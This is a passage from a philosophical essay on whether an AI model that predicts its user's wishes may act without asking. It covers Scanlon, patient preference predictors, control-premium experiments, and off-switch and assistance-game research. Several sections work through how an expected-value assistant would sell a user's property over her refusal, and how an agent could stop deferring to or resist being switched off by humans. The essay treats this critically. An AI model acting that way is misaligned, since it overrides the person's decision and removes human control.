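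Accurate prediction would do much less to satisfy the demonstrative reason for choosing. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts which scarf Scanlon would buy for his wife, and orders it. The scarf matches his taste, but it can't show that he spent an afternoon thinking about her, because he didn't. If a model furnished Ana's flat exactly as she would have, visitors would learn something true about her taste, but she couldn't take pride in having furnished it herself.

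People sometimes have reason not to want a choice. Scanlon mentions Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because nobody could then have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more. But a guard who acted on a perfect prediction of her choice wouldn't have spared her that inference. Ana faces a much milder version. If the assistant sells the cottage because she would have sold it, her brother can still say that she preferred the money to him.

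The symbolic reason depends on how other people are treated. If assistants everywhere sold property based on forecasts of the owners' choices, nobody would think less of Ana because hers did. If her brother's assistant always asked him first, she might well feel slighted. She could tell herself that her assistant copied her judgement and, unlike the teenager's mother, didn't replace it with its own, but her neighbours might not see the difference.

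Ana may not care about any of this, but Scanlon thinks moral principles have to rely on a rough, general estimate of how much a kind of choice matters to people. So a rule that assistants must ask before selling someone's property could be justified even if some owners don't care about being asked.

### Having a choice without making one

Scanlon's theory doesn't always require an answer. He imagines that his gym is closing and has told members that it will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. He means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet, but forgets. He never decided to give them up, yet the gym may give them away because he had the choice of collecting them.

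By the same reasoning, the assistant might text Ana that it will accept the offer at half past eleven unless she objects. If she read the message and ignored it, she would have had a choice. Scanlon allows, however, that when the stakes are high, only explicit and deliberate agreement may protect people well enough. His possible examples are marriage and giving away large amounts of property. Selling a cottage is probably close enough to giving away property that Ana's silence shouldn't count as agreement.

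In *Respect for what?*, Kalle Grill argues that we owe respect to both people's choices and their preferences, and that neither kind of respect can replace the other. He thinks choices matter because we are partly our acting selves. Someone who breaks a vase he couldn't have seen should perhaps still help pick up the pieces, because he broke it. If Ana prefers to sell but says no on the phone, the assistant has a reason to sell and a reason not to. But Grill's view doesn't show that the assistant must phone her. He defines respecting a choice as seeing a reason to carry it out, and Ana hasn't made a choice before the call. The reason for offering her the choice has to come from elsewhere, such as the values Scanlon describes.

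### Accepting someone's word as a duty

People can also mind being disbelieved, whatever happens afterwards. Some philosophers argue that people have a moral duty to accept certain avowals, and have developed this idea most fully for statements about gender.

In 2009, the philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher proposed an ethical account of first-person authority while writing about how some trans communities use sentences such as "I am a woman". In her view, a speaker who says this is taking on a category that makes sense of her life and her reasons for acting, rather than reporting that she meets some criterion. Bettcher holds that others have a duty to accept what the speaker says as part of respecting her as an autonomous agent. Because this authority is ethical, it doesn't depend on the speaker knowing herself better than anyone else does.

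*First-Person Authority over Gender* (Fiona Woollard, 2026) discusses two critics who think this is not enough. Gus Turyn imagines Dana, who calls a nonbinary person named Chris "they" to avoid giving offence but privately believes that Chris is a man. Turyn thinks this belief wrongs Chris even though Dana is polite, and concludes that others should treat people's gender claims as the best evidence of their gender. Graham Bex-Priestley points out that an ethical duty won't persuade someone who puts speaking the truth first, and wants an account on which sincerely claiming a gender guarantees that the claim is true.

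Woollard replies that Turyn's reasons for criticising Dana are moral ones, so they don't yet show that gender claims are good evidence. But she agrees that people could fairly object to a duty to believe claims that weren't good evidence. She therefore defends authority of three kinds, and argues that Bettcher's account can support them all:

- It is metaphysical, because a successful gender claim makes it the case that the person is that gender.
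- It is epistemic, because other people almost never know enough about someone's life, or about how she makes sense of it, to be justified in thinking that her claim has failed.
- It is ethical, because trying to find out usually invades her privacy, and presuming to judge better than she can is usually disrespectful.

None of these is absolute, since a claim can fail, for example if it reflects no real commitment. Woollard thinks this handles difficult cases, including statements people make only to mock trans people's claims, better than absolute authority would.

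People who think that being a woman or a man is a matter of biological sex hold that a person's sincere claim about their own gender can be false, and they deny that others have a duty to believe it. Woollard's main argument concerns the authority people have within practices that already include trans people, so it isn't addressed to these critics. She also follows Bettcher in holding that the dominant practice, which ties gender to bodies, is abusive and rests on false beliefs, though its defenders would dispute this. Bex-Priestley disagrees with Woollard from the opposite direction and wants the authority to be stronger.

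The metaphysical claim mostly doesn't apply to Ana. Saying she wants to sell doesn't make her want to, and a person can want something she has never avowed. The epistemic claim applies to ordinary friends but not to a perfect predictor. Woollard points out that even her spouse and parents have seen only parts of her life, and only from outside. A model that was never wrong about what Ana wants would not have this gap in its knowledge of her wants.

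The point about privacy carries over best. If Ana says she wants to sell and the assistant searches her messages to her sister to check whether she means it, she can object even if the messages confirm it. The point about disrespect carries over only in part, because it isn't arrogant to think you know better when you do. A friend who helps Ana sell while privately thinking she will regret it doesn't seem to wrong her in the way Turyn thinks Dana wrongs Chris. For ordinary wants, then, a duty to act on what someone says is easier to defend than a duty to believe it. The assistant could tell Ana it thinks she is making a mistake, and then do as she asks.

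### What people pay to keep control

Economists have studied whether people value making decisions apart from what the decisions get them. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants decide whether to keep control of a risky project or hand it to someone else. Whoever had control chose the project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost money but made success more likely. The participants who started with control stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make for them to hand over the project. At that minimum, they should have found handing it over and keeping it equally attractive.

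Keeping control and handing it over each amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds. The researchers later asked the same participants what each lottery was worth to them when nobody's control was at stake. On average, they valued the lottery from handing over control about 17% more, so they had given up control only in exchange for a better gamble.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment that used a quiz. Participants looked at ten puzzles from their own quiz and ten from a partner's, for 15 seconds each (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012, an earlier version of the paper). They estimated how likely they were to solve each of their own puzzles and how likely their partner was to solve each of the others. They then made ten choices between two bets, with their estimates on the screen. One bet paid $20 if they got a particular puzzle right, and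 the other paid $20 if their partner got a different one right.

Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. Betting on herself is worth $10 on average and betting on her partner is worth $11, so she gives up about 9% of her expected earnings by choosing herself. If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings.

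Participants varied widely around this average. In the 2012 analysis, the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants would pay something to depend on themselves, and some would pay not to. The sums were also small, so bets on $20 puzzles don't show that Ana would pay eight per cent of her £240,000, or £19,200, to decide about the cottage herself.

### Whether distrust explains it

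Both experiments largely rule out one explanation for what they measured, that people want to be asked only because they expect others to get it wrong. In Bartling's experiment, the participants' own thresholds set the odds. In the quiz, any doubts about a partner's ability should already have lowered the estimate for that partner.

Participants might still have been less sure of their estimates for a stranger than for themselves. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how confident the partner was. Others also learned the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had solved the same puzzle. Owens and colleagues found little sign that this information reduced the premium.

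But neither experiment involved predicting what the participant would have chosen. In Bartling's experiment, the other person had their own interests. In the quiz experiment, participants were always asked which bet to take, and they were choosing whose answers their money would depend on. The results therefore show that some people will pay to have outcomes depend on themselves, but not that people would pay to answer a question when somebody already knows what they will say.

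It is also unclear why people value control. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan in which the only significant motive was a desire for self-reliance, not for power or independence from others. But *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2014 study by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred others not to affect their payoffs. If Ana wants to rely on herself, she loses something whenever the assistant acts without her. If she dislikes interference from others, it matters whether she sees a model trained on her own messages as somebody else.

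Outside the laboratory, distrust is harder to rule out. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes surveys about a bookseller that predicts which books customers will want, then sends the books and charges for them. Most people objected to being enrolled automatically, even though they could return the books. They may have wanted to choose for themselves, or they may have expected to have to return many books. *Don't patronize me!* also cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did unless they could adjust the results slightly. That could show a wish to contribute, but it could also show distrust, since even a small adjustment lets people correct what looks like a mistake.

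In a more direct test, researchers would seal a forecast before each of a participant's choices and show it to her afterwards. Once she had seen a series of forecasts all match, they could let her pay a few pence to make the next choice herself instead of having the forecast carried out. If she trusted the forecasts and still paid, she would be paying for something other than a better result.

### Wanting to be left alone

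*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority placed some value on freedom in itself. This doesn't mean they would want an assistant to ask them more questions, because answering takes time. At a minute each, 40 questions a day would take over 240 hours a year.

Many people are happy to let others decide. Bloom and Paul mention diners who let the waiter choose, and Scanlon would sometimes let his more sophisticated friends order for him. But these people have usually agreed to this. Scanlon notes that people also differ in how much they value having a choice about whether to choose. Ana could tell the assistant once never to ask her about restaurants and always to ask her about property.

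A person may also want to avoid a particular question for reasons other than the time it takes. Scanlon might prefer not to be the one who decides whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because people could read his answer as a verdict on merit or on loyalty. If the assistant phones Ana while her brother is sitting next to her, she has to disappoint him or turn down the money in front of him. A text she can read in the taxi would still let her decide before midnight.

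## Patients who cannot be asked

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults were unable to decide for themselves when an important treatment decision was due. Someone else has to decide for these patients, so medical ethicists have debated in more detail than anyone else whether a prediction can replace a person's answer.

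When a patient cannot decide for herself, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for her. Surrogates are generally expected to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have if she were able to. If nobody knows enough about her for that, they should choose whatever is best for her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who collapses one morning with a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

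### How often relatives are right

To measure how well surrogates predict patients' choices, researchers ask people whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in an imagined emergency. They separately ask each person's surrogate to guess the answers. One scenario, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describes a stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

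*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 of these studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, gives a similar median of 71%. In one of the studies it covers, however, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

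High accuracy rates can make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time.

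### From surveys to a person's own emails

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would then use the same facts about an unconscious patient to estimate what she would want. Rid and Wendler thought that, for an average person, it would be at least as accurate as surrogates. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for it. A prediction could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, determine the treatment unless a relative objected, or determine the treatment unless there was a compelling reason to think the prediction did not fit the patient's values.

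Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4, which would use a language model instead. Developers would fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text, which could include the patient's emails and blog posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with her doctors, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. They could give the medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times. The P4 would also estimate how certain she would be of her choice and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that S would want to stay on artificial feeding even if most women like her would not.

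### Seventy per cent

Starke, Schopp and colleagues built what they describe as the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing and retirement (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). It predicts whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one version on demographic facts, another on information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about people's preferences. They repeatedly trained each version on data from four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. The most accurate version averaged 70.6%, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

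The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6%, because the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. But the result covers only one treatment, and none of the three versions was the kind of language model Earp's group proposed.

Other researchers have tested language models on synthetic patients, whose choices a computer generates from data about real ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received 28 choices between cancer treatments from each of 50 synthetic patients and predicted another 20. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, GPT-4 predicted a choice between two donor kidneys, sometimes from only one earlier choice. A statistical formula generated the kidney patients' choices, so the test can't show how well GPT-4 would predict choices that depend on considerations the formula leaves out. *Using Artificial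 Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025) concludes that language models can predict better than caregivers, but it assumes that caregivers are right only 50% of the time, below the 68% that Shalowitz and colleagues found.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer every published criticism of the P4 that they know of. They are more optimistic about accuracy, partly because Park and colleagues' interview-based models scored about 85% on survey questions. They say a P4 with similar accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is a normalised figure and the surrogates' 68% isn't. If patients repeated only 80% of their own answers when asked again, the surrogates' normalised accuracy would also be 85% (0.68/0.80).

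### Other women's reasons

Suppose Rid and Wendler's predictor predicts that S would want to stop artificial feeding, because most young women with her background would. Some critics object that a decision made for S should rest only on her own reasons and values. She might refuse feeding because she would hate to be helpless, but she is unlikely to refuse it because other women her age would.

Earp and colleagues reply that nobody applies this standard to relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife said last week, most people would think acting on his report respects her wishes, even if he has no idea why she said it. This reply is convincing, because S's reasons for refusing can differ from her husband's reasons for believing she would refuse. But statistics about other women would be the same even if S were an exception, a weakness the husband's report lacks. A model of S's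 own writings might avoid this problem, which is the main attraction of the personalised version.

Patients may also care how others work out what they want. Someone might resent a prediction based on her religion, or on jokes she posted at 19. Earp and colleagues would let people choose which information a P4 may use, or refuse to have one, but this protects only people who are asked while they can still answer.

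### Sounding like the patient

Starke and Jox (2024) raised a different worry in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, before they helped to build their own predictor. After fine-tuning, a language model might still give the most common view in its original training data, but express it in the patient's favourite phrases. This worry is realistic, because the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave answers closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

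Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly a model reflects the patient's own text, and that only experiments can show how well this works. But even if experiments showed how often such models rely on their original training instead of the patient's text, they couldn't show whether the model had done so in S's case, and she can't correct it. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that a fine-tuned model's output can't currently be traced reliably to a particular message. She also thinks a plea to be allowed to die would distress relatives if it were written in the patient's own style. Developers could avoid this by making the model use neutral language, but the relatives still wouldn't know what the prediction was based on.

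Starke and Jox also expect that relatives would no longer feel free to disagree with a predictor once it had proved more accurate than they were. Earp's group would make its use optional for families and start with small trials that measure how much pressure people feel to defer to it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of predictors, but many thought that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. These interviews don't show how easily a tired relative could ignore a prediction after seeing it.

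### Alice's messages

Marchegiani mainly argues that a P4 is useless whatever the patient has written. In her example, Alice is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash, and if she survives on life support she will be completely paralysed. If she had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and on a machine, her family could read the message itself. They would also see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, which fine-tuning would obscure. But if Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 can only rely on patterns in other people's text. It would then seem more personal than Rid and Wendler's predictor without being so.

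The evidence will often conflict. Alice might have repeated her church's teaching against withdrawing life support for most of her life, then begun to doubt it in private conversations with a friend. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the view that appears most often, even if Alice no longer held it. Marchegiani would prefer a "Patient Preference Retriever", which searches the patient's messages and shows the family relevant quotations on both sides, with their dates and sources. She admits that this would expose more of Alice's private life than a P4 would, and might leave the family undecided.

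Her argument works well when one message answers the question, but she neglects evidence that means little until it is combined. Her sample search results include Alice's remark that her faith is a big part of who she is, and her worry about leaving her children. Alice doesn't say in either remark what she would want after this crash. With the retriever, relatives still have to work out what the remarks imply together, and relatives predict wrongly about a third of the time. A P4 might do this better or worse, and only a direct comparison could settle that.

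The two proposals could also be combined. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 might support its prediction with a reason, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then look up the email and judge it for themselves.

### Her values and her say

Even a P4 that was right about S's values wouldn't give her a say in her treatment. In Enoch's terms, it would serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* applies this distinction to predictors. The philosopher Marco Annoni similarly argues that acting on a patient's preference respects her autonomy only if she expressed it through an act of self-determination. An offhand remark in an email usually isn't such an act.

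According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp's group accepts that autonomy involves more than getting what one prefers, but thinks it can be respected to different degrees. This is a good answer for a patient like S, who left no instructions, because neither her parents nor a committee of doctors could let her make the final decision. A treatment that fits her values at least serves the part of autonomy that others can still protect. The answer is weaker for a confused patient who can still express some wishes, and Earp's group agrees that doctors should ask such patients about their wishes.

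S could have had more of a say if she had approved the use of a P4 while she was well, just as Ana could tell her assistant to act on its model of her.

Earp and colleagues prefer a P4 that predicts the choice that best fits a patient's values over one that predicts the choice she would actually make. Like Enoch, they would therefore treat an unconscious patient who would have refused only out of a fear of needles. But the studies of relatives and the Swiss experiment both compared predictions with people's stated answers. By that standard, a P4 that correctly disregarded a fear of needles would be counted as wrong whenever the fear determined the patient's answer. Developers would need another way to check whether the P4 had identified her values, and it would be more complicated than asking a question and recording the reply.

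### Asking sooner

Some patients have left an advance directive, a document with treatment instructions in case they become unable to decide. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for preferring such instructions to even very accurate predictions. One is that the instructions are direct evidence of what the patient wanted. The other comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who writes one is making a decision about her treatment, as well as giving others evidence of what she would choose.

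Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put at least as much effort into software that helps people think about their wishes and record them. Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted advance care planning for decades with little success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler concede that the record is mixed, but think this shows that people need better help with planning. Poor results from existing programmes are a reason to try something else, but they aren't evidence that a P4 would do better. People who never make plans will still need someone to decide for them.

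Several commentators have suggested a compromise, in which a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) drafts an advance directive that the person can correct while she is well. She would then be asked whether the prediction is right. She would need to read the draft carefully, because participants in choice-blindness experiments often accepted and defended choices they had not made.

Drafting might also get her to think about the subject for the first time. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, argues that contemplating death helps people identify which of their preferences matter most, and that they may lose this benefit if they leave the task to a P4.

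### Patients who can still answer

The best case for a P4 assumes that nobody can ask the patient. Earp and colleagues intend it for people who haven't left enough information about their wishes, and say it helps most when there is no relative to consult. The only alternative is then to rely on other people's guesses, so being right slightly more often than a husband is a real advantage. Using a P4 also doesn't deprive S of the chance to make up her mind or give permission, since she can no longer do either.

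Ana can do both, so her assistant's forecast has to be weighed against her own answer. A P4 could therefore predict patients' choices better than any relative without giving doctors a reason to use it instead of asking a patient who is awake. Similarly, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* allows AI to suggest priorities or prompt questions, but not to replace the account of a patient who can take part.

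Some patients can't answer now but will be able to soon. Suppose a surgeon finds a second problem during an operation and could treat it immediately or wait until the patient wakes. If waiting is safe, the surgeon should wait and ask, even if a P4 has never been wrong about this patient. If waiting would endanger her life, a prediction may be the best guide available, but only for what has to be done before she wakes.

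## When an assistant that maximises expected value should ask

Ana's assistant has already forecast her choice, but it could also phone and ask her. Decision theorists judge such a call by the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting on what one already believes. An assistant that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. On this account, it should phone Ana whenever the expected gain from hearing her answer outweighs the interruption.

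### What the call is worth

Suppose a sale is worth +100 if Ana wants it and −200 if she doesn't, and keeping the cottage is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that she wants to sell. If the assistant sells without calling, the expected value is

100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200,

which is positive only when *p* is above 2/3. If it calls and she truthfully says what she wants, it sells only when she wants to, and the expected value is 100*p*. When *p* is at least 2/3, the call therefore adds

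100*p* − (300*p* − 200) = 200(1 − *p*).

The call helps only if she says no, and then it prevents a loss of 200. Her answer is worth 20 when *p* is 0.9, 2 when *p* is 0.99, and nothing when *p* is 1. If interrupting her dinner is a loss of 3, the assistant should call when *p* is 0.9 but not when it is 0.99.

If the decision were about a restaurant and the stakes were 100 times smaller, Ana's answer at *p* = 0.9 would be worth only 0.2, which helps explain why few people would want a call about it. But a perfect predictor of what Ana wants would never have a reason to call her about anything, since even the smallest interruption would outweigh the value of her answer.

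### Selling against her refusal

People don't always say what they want. Suppose Ana's answer misstates her preference 5% of the time, because she is tired or her brother is listening. The assistant is 99% sure that she wants to sell, but it calls anyway, and she says no. As in the earlier comparison of Ana with her model, only the model is right in 4.95% of cases and only Ana in 0.95%. After her "no", the probability that she wants to sell is 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or about 0.84, which is still above 2/3. Selling now has an expected value of about 52 and keeping the cottage has a value of 0, so the assistant sells it even though Ana has just told it not to.

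The table shows how the result depends on the assistant's confidence before the call.

| Probability that she wants to sell | Value of a truthful answer | Value of an answer that is wrong 5% of the time | Probability after she says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 53.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 14.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 4.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Above about 0.974, a "no" from Ana can't change what the assistant does, so her answer is worth nothing to it and it has no reason to call. In practice, she would rarely be overruled after refusing, because she would usually not be asked and would find out only once the cottage had gone.

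A larger loss from an unwanted sale raises the confidence the assistant needs to sell over her refusal, but some level of confidence is always enough, as long as the loss is finite and her answers are sometimes wrong. If an unwanted sale were worth −600, for example, the assistant would respect her "no" at *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 0.999, it would sell unless the loss was greater than about 5,250.

The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation counts Ana's "no" only as evidence and leaves out that she is also withholding permission. If her "no" were only evidence, with a 5% error rate, ignoring it would be sensible.

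### From approval to the off switch

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that act on predicted approval. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action if they considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Calling first is one of those possible actions, so an approval-directed assistant would call Ana if it predicted that she would rate a sale without a call poorly, even if it had no doubt about her answer. But it would still be relying on a prediction of her approval, and if it predicted that she wouldn't mind, it would sell without hearing from her.

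Two years later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described a game in which a human and a robot share the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, though both know how likely each possibility was at the start. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it, without a programmer specifying either behaviour. Researchers now call these assistance games. They fit Ana's case if her preference is a fixed fact that she knows and the assistant has to discover.

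Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this framework to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person decides whether the action goes ahead. When the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

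- the chance that the action is good, multiplied by how good it would be
- the chance that it is bad, multiplied by how bad it would be

With Ana's figures, these are 100*p* and 200(1 − *p*). The second is smaller whenever *p* is above 2/3, which again gives the formula for the value of her answer.

The incentive to wait therefore disappears as the robot becomes certain. If a certain robot also expects the person to make mistakes, it does better by not waiting. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. By the same reasoning, an assistant that was certain Ana wanted to sell would expect asking her to carry a 5% chance of losing a good sale, because that is her error rate.

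*The Off-Switch Game* uses a more generous model of human error than a flat 5% rate, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If Ana wrongly refuses a wanted sale 5% of the time, the same formula implies that she would wrongly allow an unwanted sale only about 0.3% of the time, because the stakes are twice as large. This barely helps her, since after a "no" at *p* = 0.99, the probability that she wants to sell is 0.83 instead of 0.84. The paper assumes a bell curve for the robot's beliefs in this part of the analysis, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and human error.

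Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that is too unsure of what people want will be of little use to them. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Obedience and missing features

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits has to accept the person's decision, so it can overrule her only by not waiting. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that hears an order first and then decides whether to follow it, which is closer to Ana saying no on the phone. They proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a mistaken one. Otherwise the robot does better by estimating what she wants from all her orders so far and acting on that estimate. In their simulations,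 the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out features the human cared about. These robots were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed too much, which is the safer error.

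Ana's promise to give her brother one more summer at the cottage could easily be a feature missing from the model. If the model cannot represent promises, it will classify her refusal of a good price as a mistake, and further observation may not correct that classification. Its 99% confidence would then also be wrong, and she could not correct it by saying no.

Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have done the same thing by acting on its estimate after a single order. A robot using their preferred estimation method should nearly always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience until the models are much better. This is good advice for a fallible assistant, but it gives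 no reason to obey Ana once the model is right.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Uncertainty can make an assistant defer only while asking could still teach it something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an objection on this, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI is unsure what it should aim for and thinks that people know better. Its uncertainty seems to give it a reason to let them switch it off, but it would do better to stay on, learn everything it can from watching people, and then pursue the goal it has inferred. It will average over any uncertainty that observation can't remove, and from then on it has no more reason to defer than an AI with a fixed goal. An AI that foresees this may resist being switched off now.

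*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has something to learn from people, but once they have told it the colour is red, it has no further use for them.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replies that the AI in the example could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start, by giving every goal without paperclips a probability of zero. He says an AI that started without ruling out any goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If its designers had ruled out people's exact goals but left in one that gave them 99.9% of what they wanted, he adds, people would probably still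 be better off than they could manage by themselves.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops asking when "information value has dropped below cost of information", which can happen before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone knows how to write down, its best guess at that point would still be far from what people value.

Ana's overruled refusal is a small example of what Yudkowsky describes, because the assistant stops deferring to her at 97.4%, short of certainty. Yudkowsky is right that learning from people doesn't give an agent a lasting reason to defer to them, and Russell is right that the harm this does depends on whether the agent has learned the truth. But the missing features in Milli's simulations suggest that a designer can accidentally rule out the truth through an oversight less strange than a paperclip obsession, such as forgetting that people keep promises.

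### What newer models add

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete files for its user, but the code works on only one of two versions of her operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version she has. Running modern code on the older system crashes it, the worst outcome, with a loss of 5, while running old code on the newer system brings a loss of only 1. The pair can average a payoff of at most 1 if the assistant always asks, but they average 1.75 if it runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code.

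Asking is less valuable in this example because the user has to answer without seeing what the assistant sees. Garber and colleagues also show that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that receives the information can decide alone. In Ana's case, the assistant could read her the offer and the price of the cottage next door, and leave the decision to her. But they also prove that an assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows, as Ana's assistant would if it had a perfect model of her.

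Two papers from 2025 look more closely at human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* finds that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* restates the off-switch game using the probability that the human prefers the action and the probability that she acts rationally, which are essentially the two numbers in Ana's case.

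Other researchers have made assistance games more practical. Earlier experiments typically involved about ten or fewer possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a method for an environment with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated interactions between a human and an assistant in which the human's private state can change between rounds. Both papers still assume that the human's preference exists before the assistant learns about it.

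In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human can work out what the robot believes and choose her action accordingly. This could matter a great deal on the phone, because if the assistant says "I'm 99% sure that you want to sell" and Ana still says no, her answer is less likely to be a slip. At *p* = 0.99, her "no" is enough to stop the sale if her error rate is below about 2%. A more confident model would require a lower error rate, below about 0.2% at *p* = 0.999.

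None of this gives a fully informed assistant a reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent which treats its goal as settled will treat human intervention as harmful to that goal, and that even an uncertain agent may stop deferring if it can get the same information elsewhere. Ana's old messages are such a source. The paper also discusses Christiano's suggestion that developers could obtain deference by rewarding it in training. An assistant might then defer because of its training, regardless of how much the person's answer would be worth to an agent that maximises expected value.

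### Giving the question a value of its own

If it is wrong to sell over Ana's refusal, something in the calculation has to change. A modest change is to add a value, *v*, for being asked, which could stand for the reasons that Scanlon describes and for the premium that some people pay to keep control. If a call costs *c*, the assistant should then ring Ana whenever

200(1 − *p*) + *v* > *c*.

Even an assistant that predicted Ana's choices perfectly would have to call her if *v* was greater than *c*. Without asking, it could still choose restaurants, where *v* is small, and deal with a burst pipe while she is on a plane.

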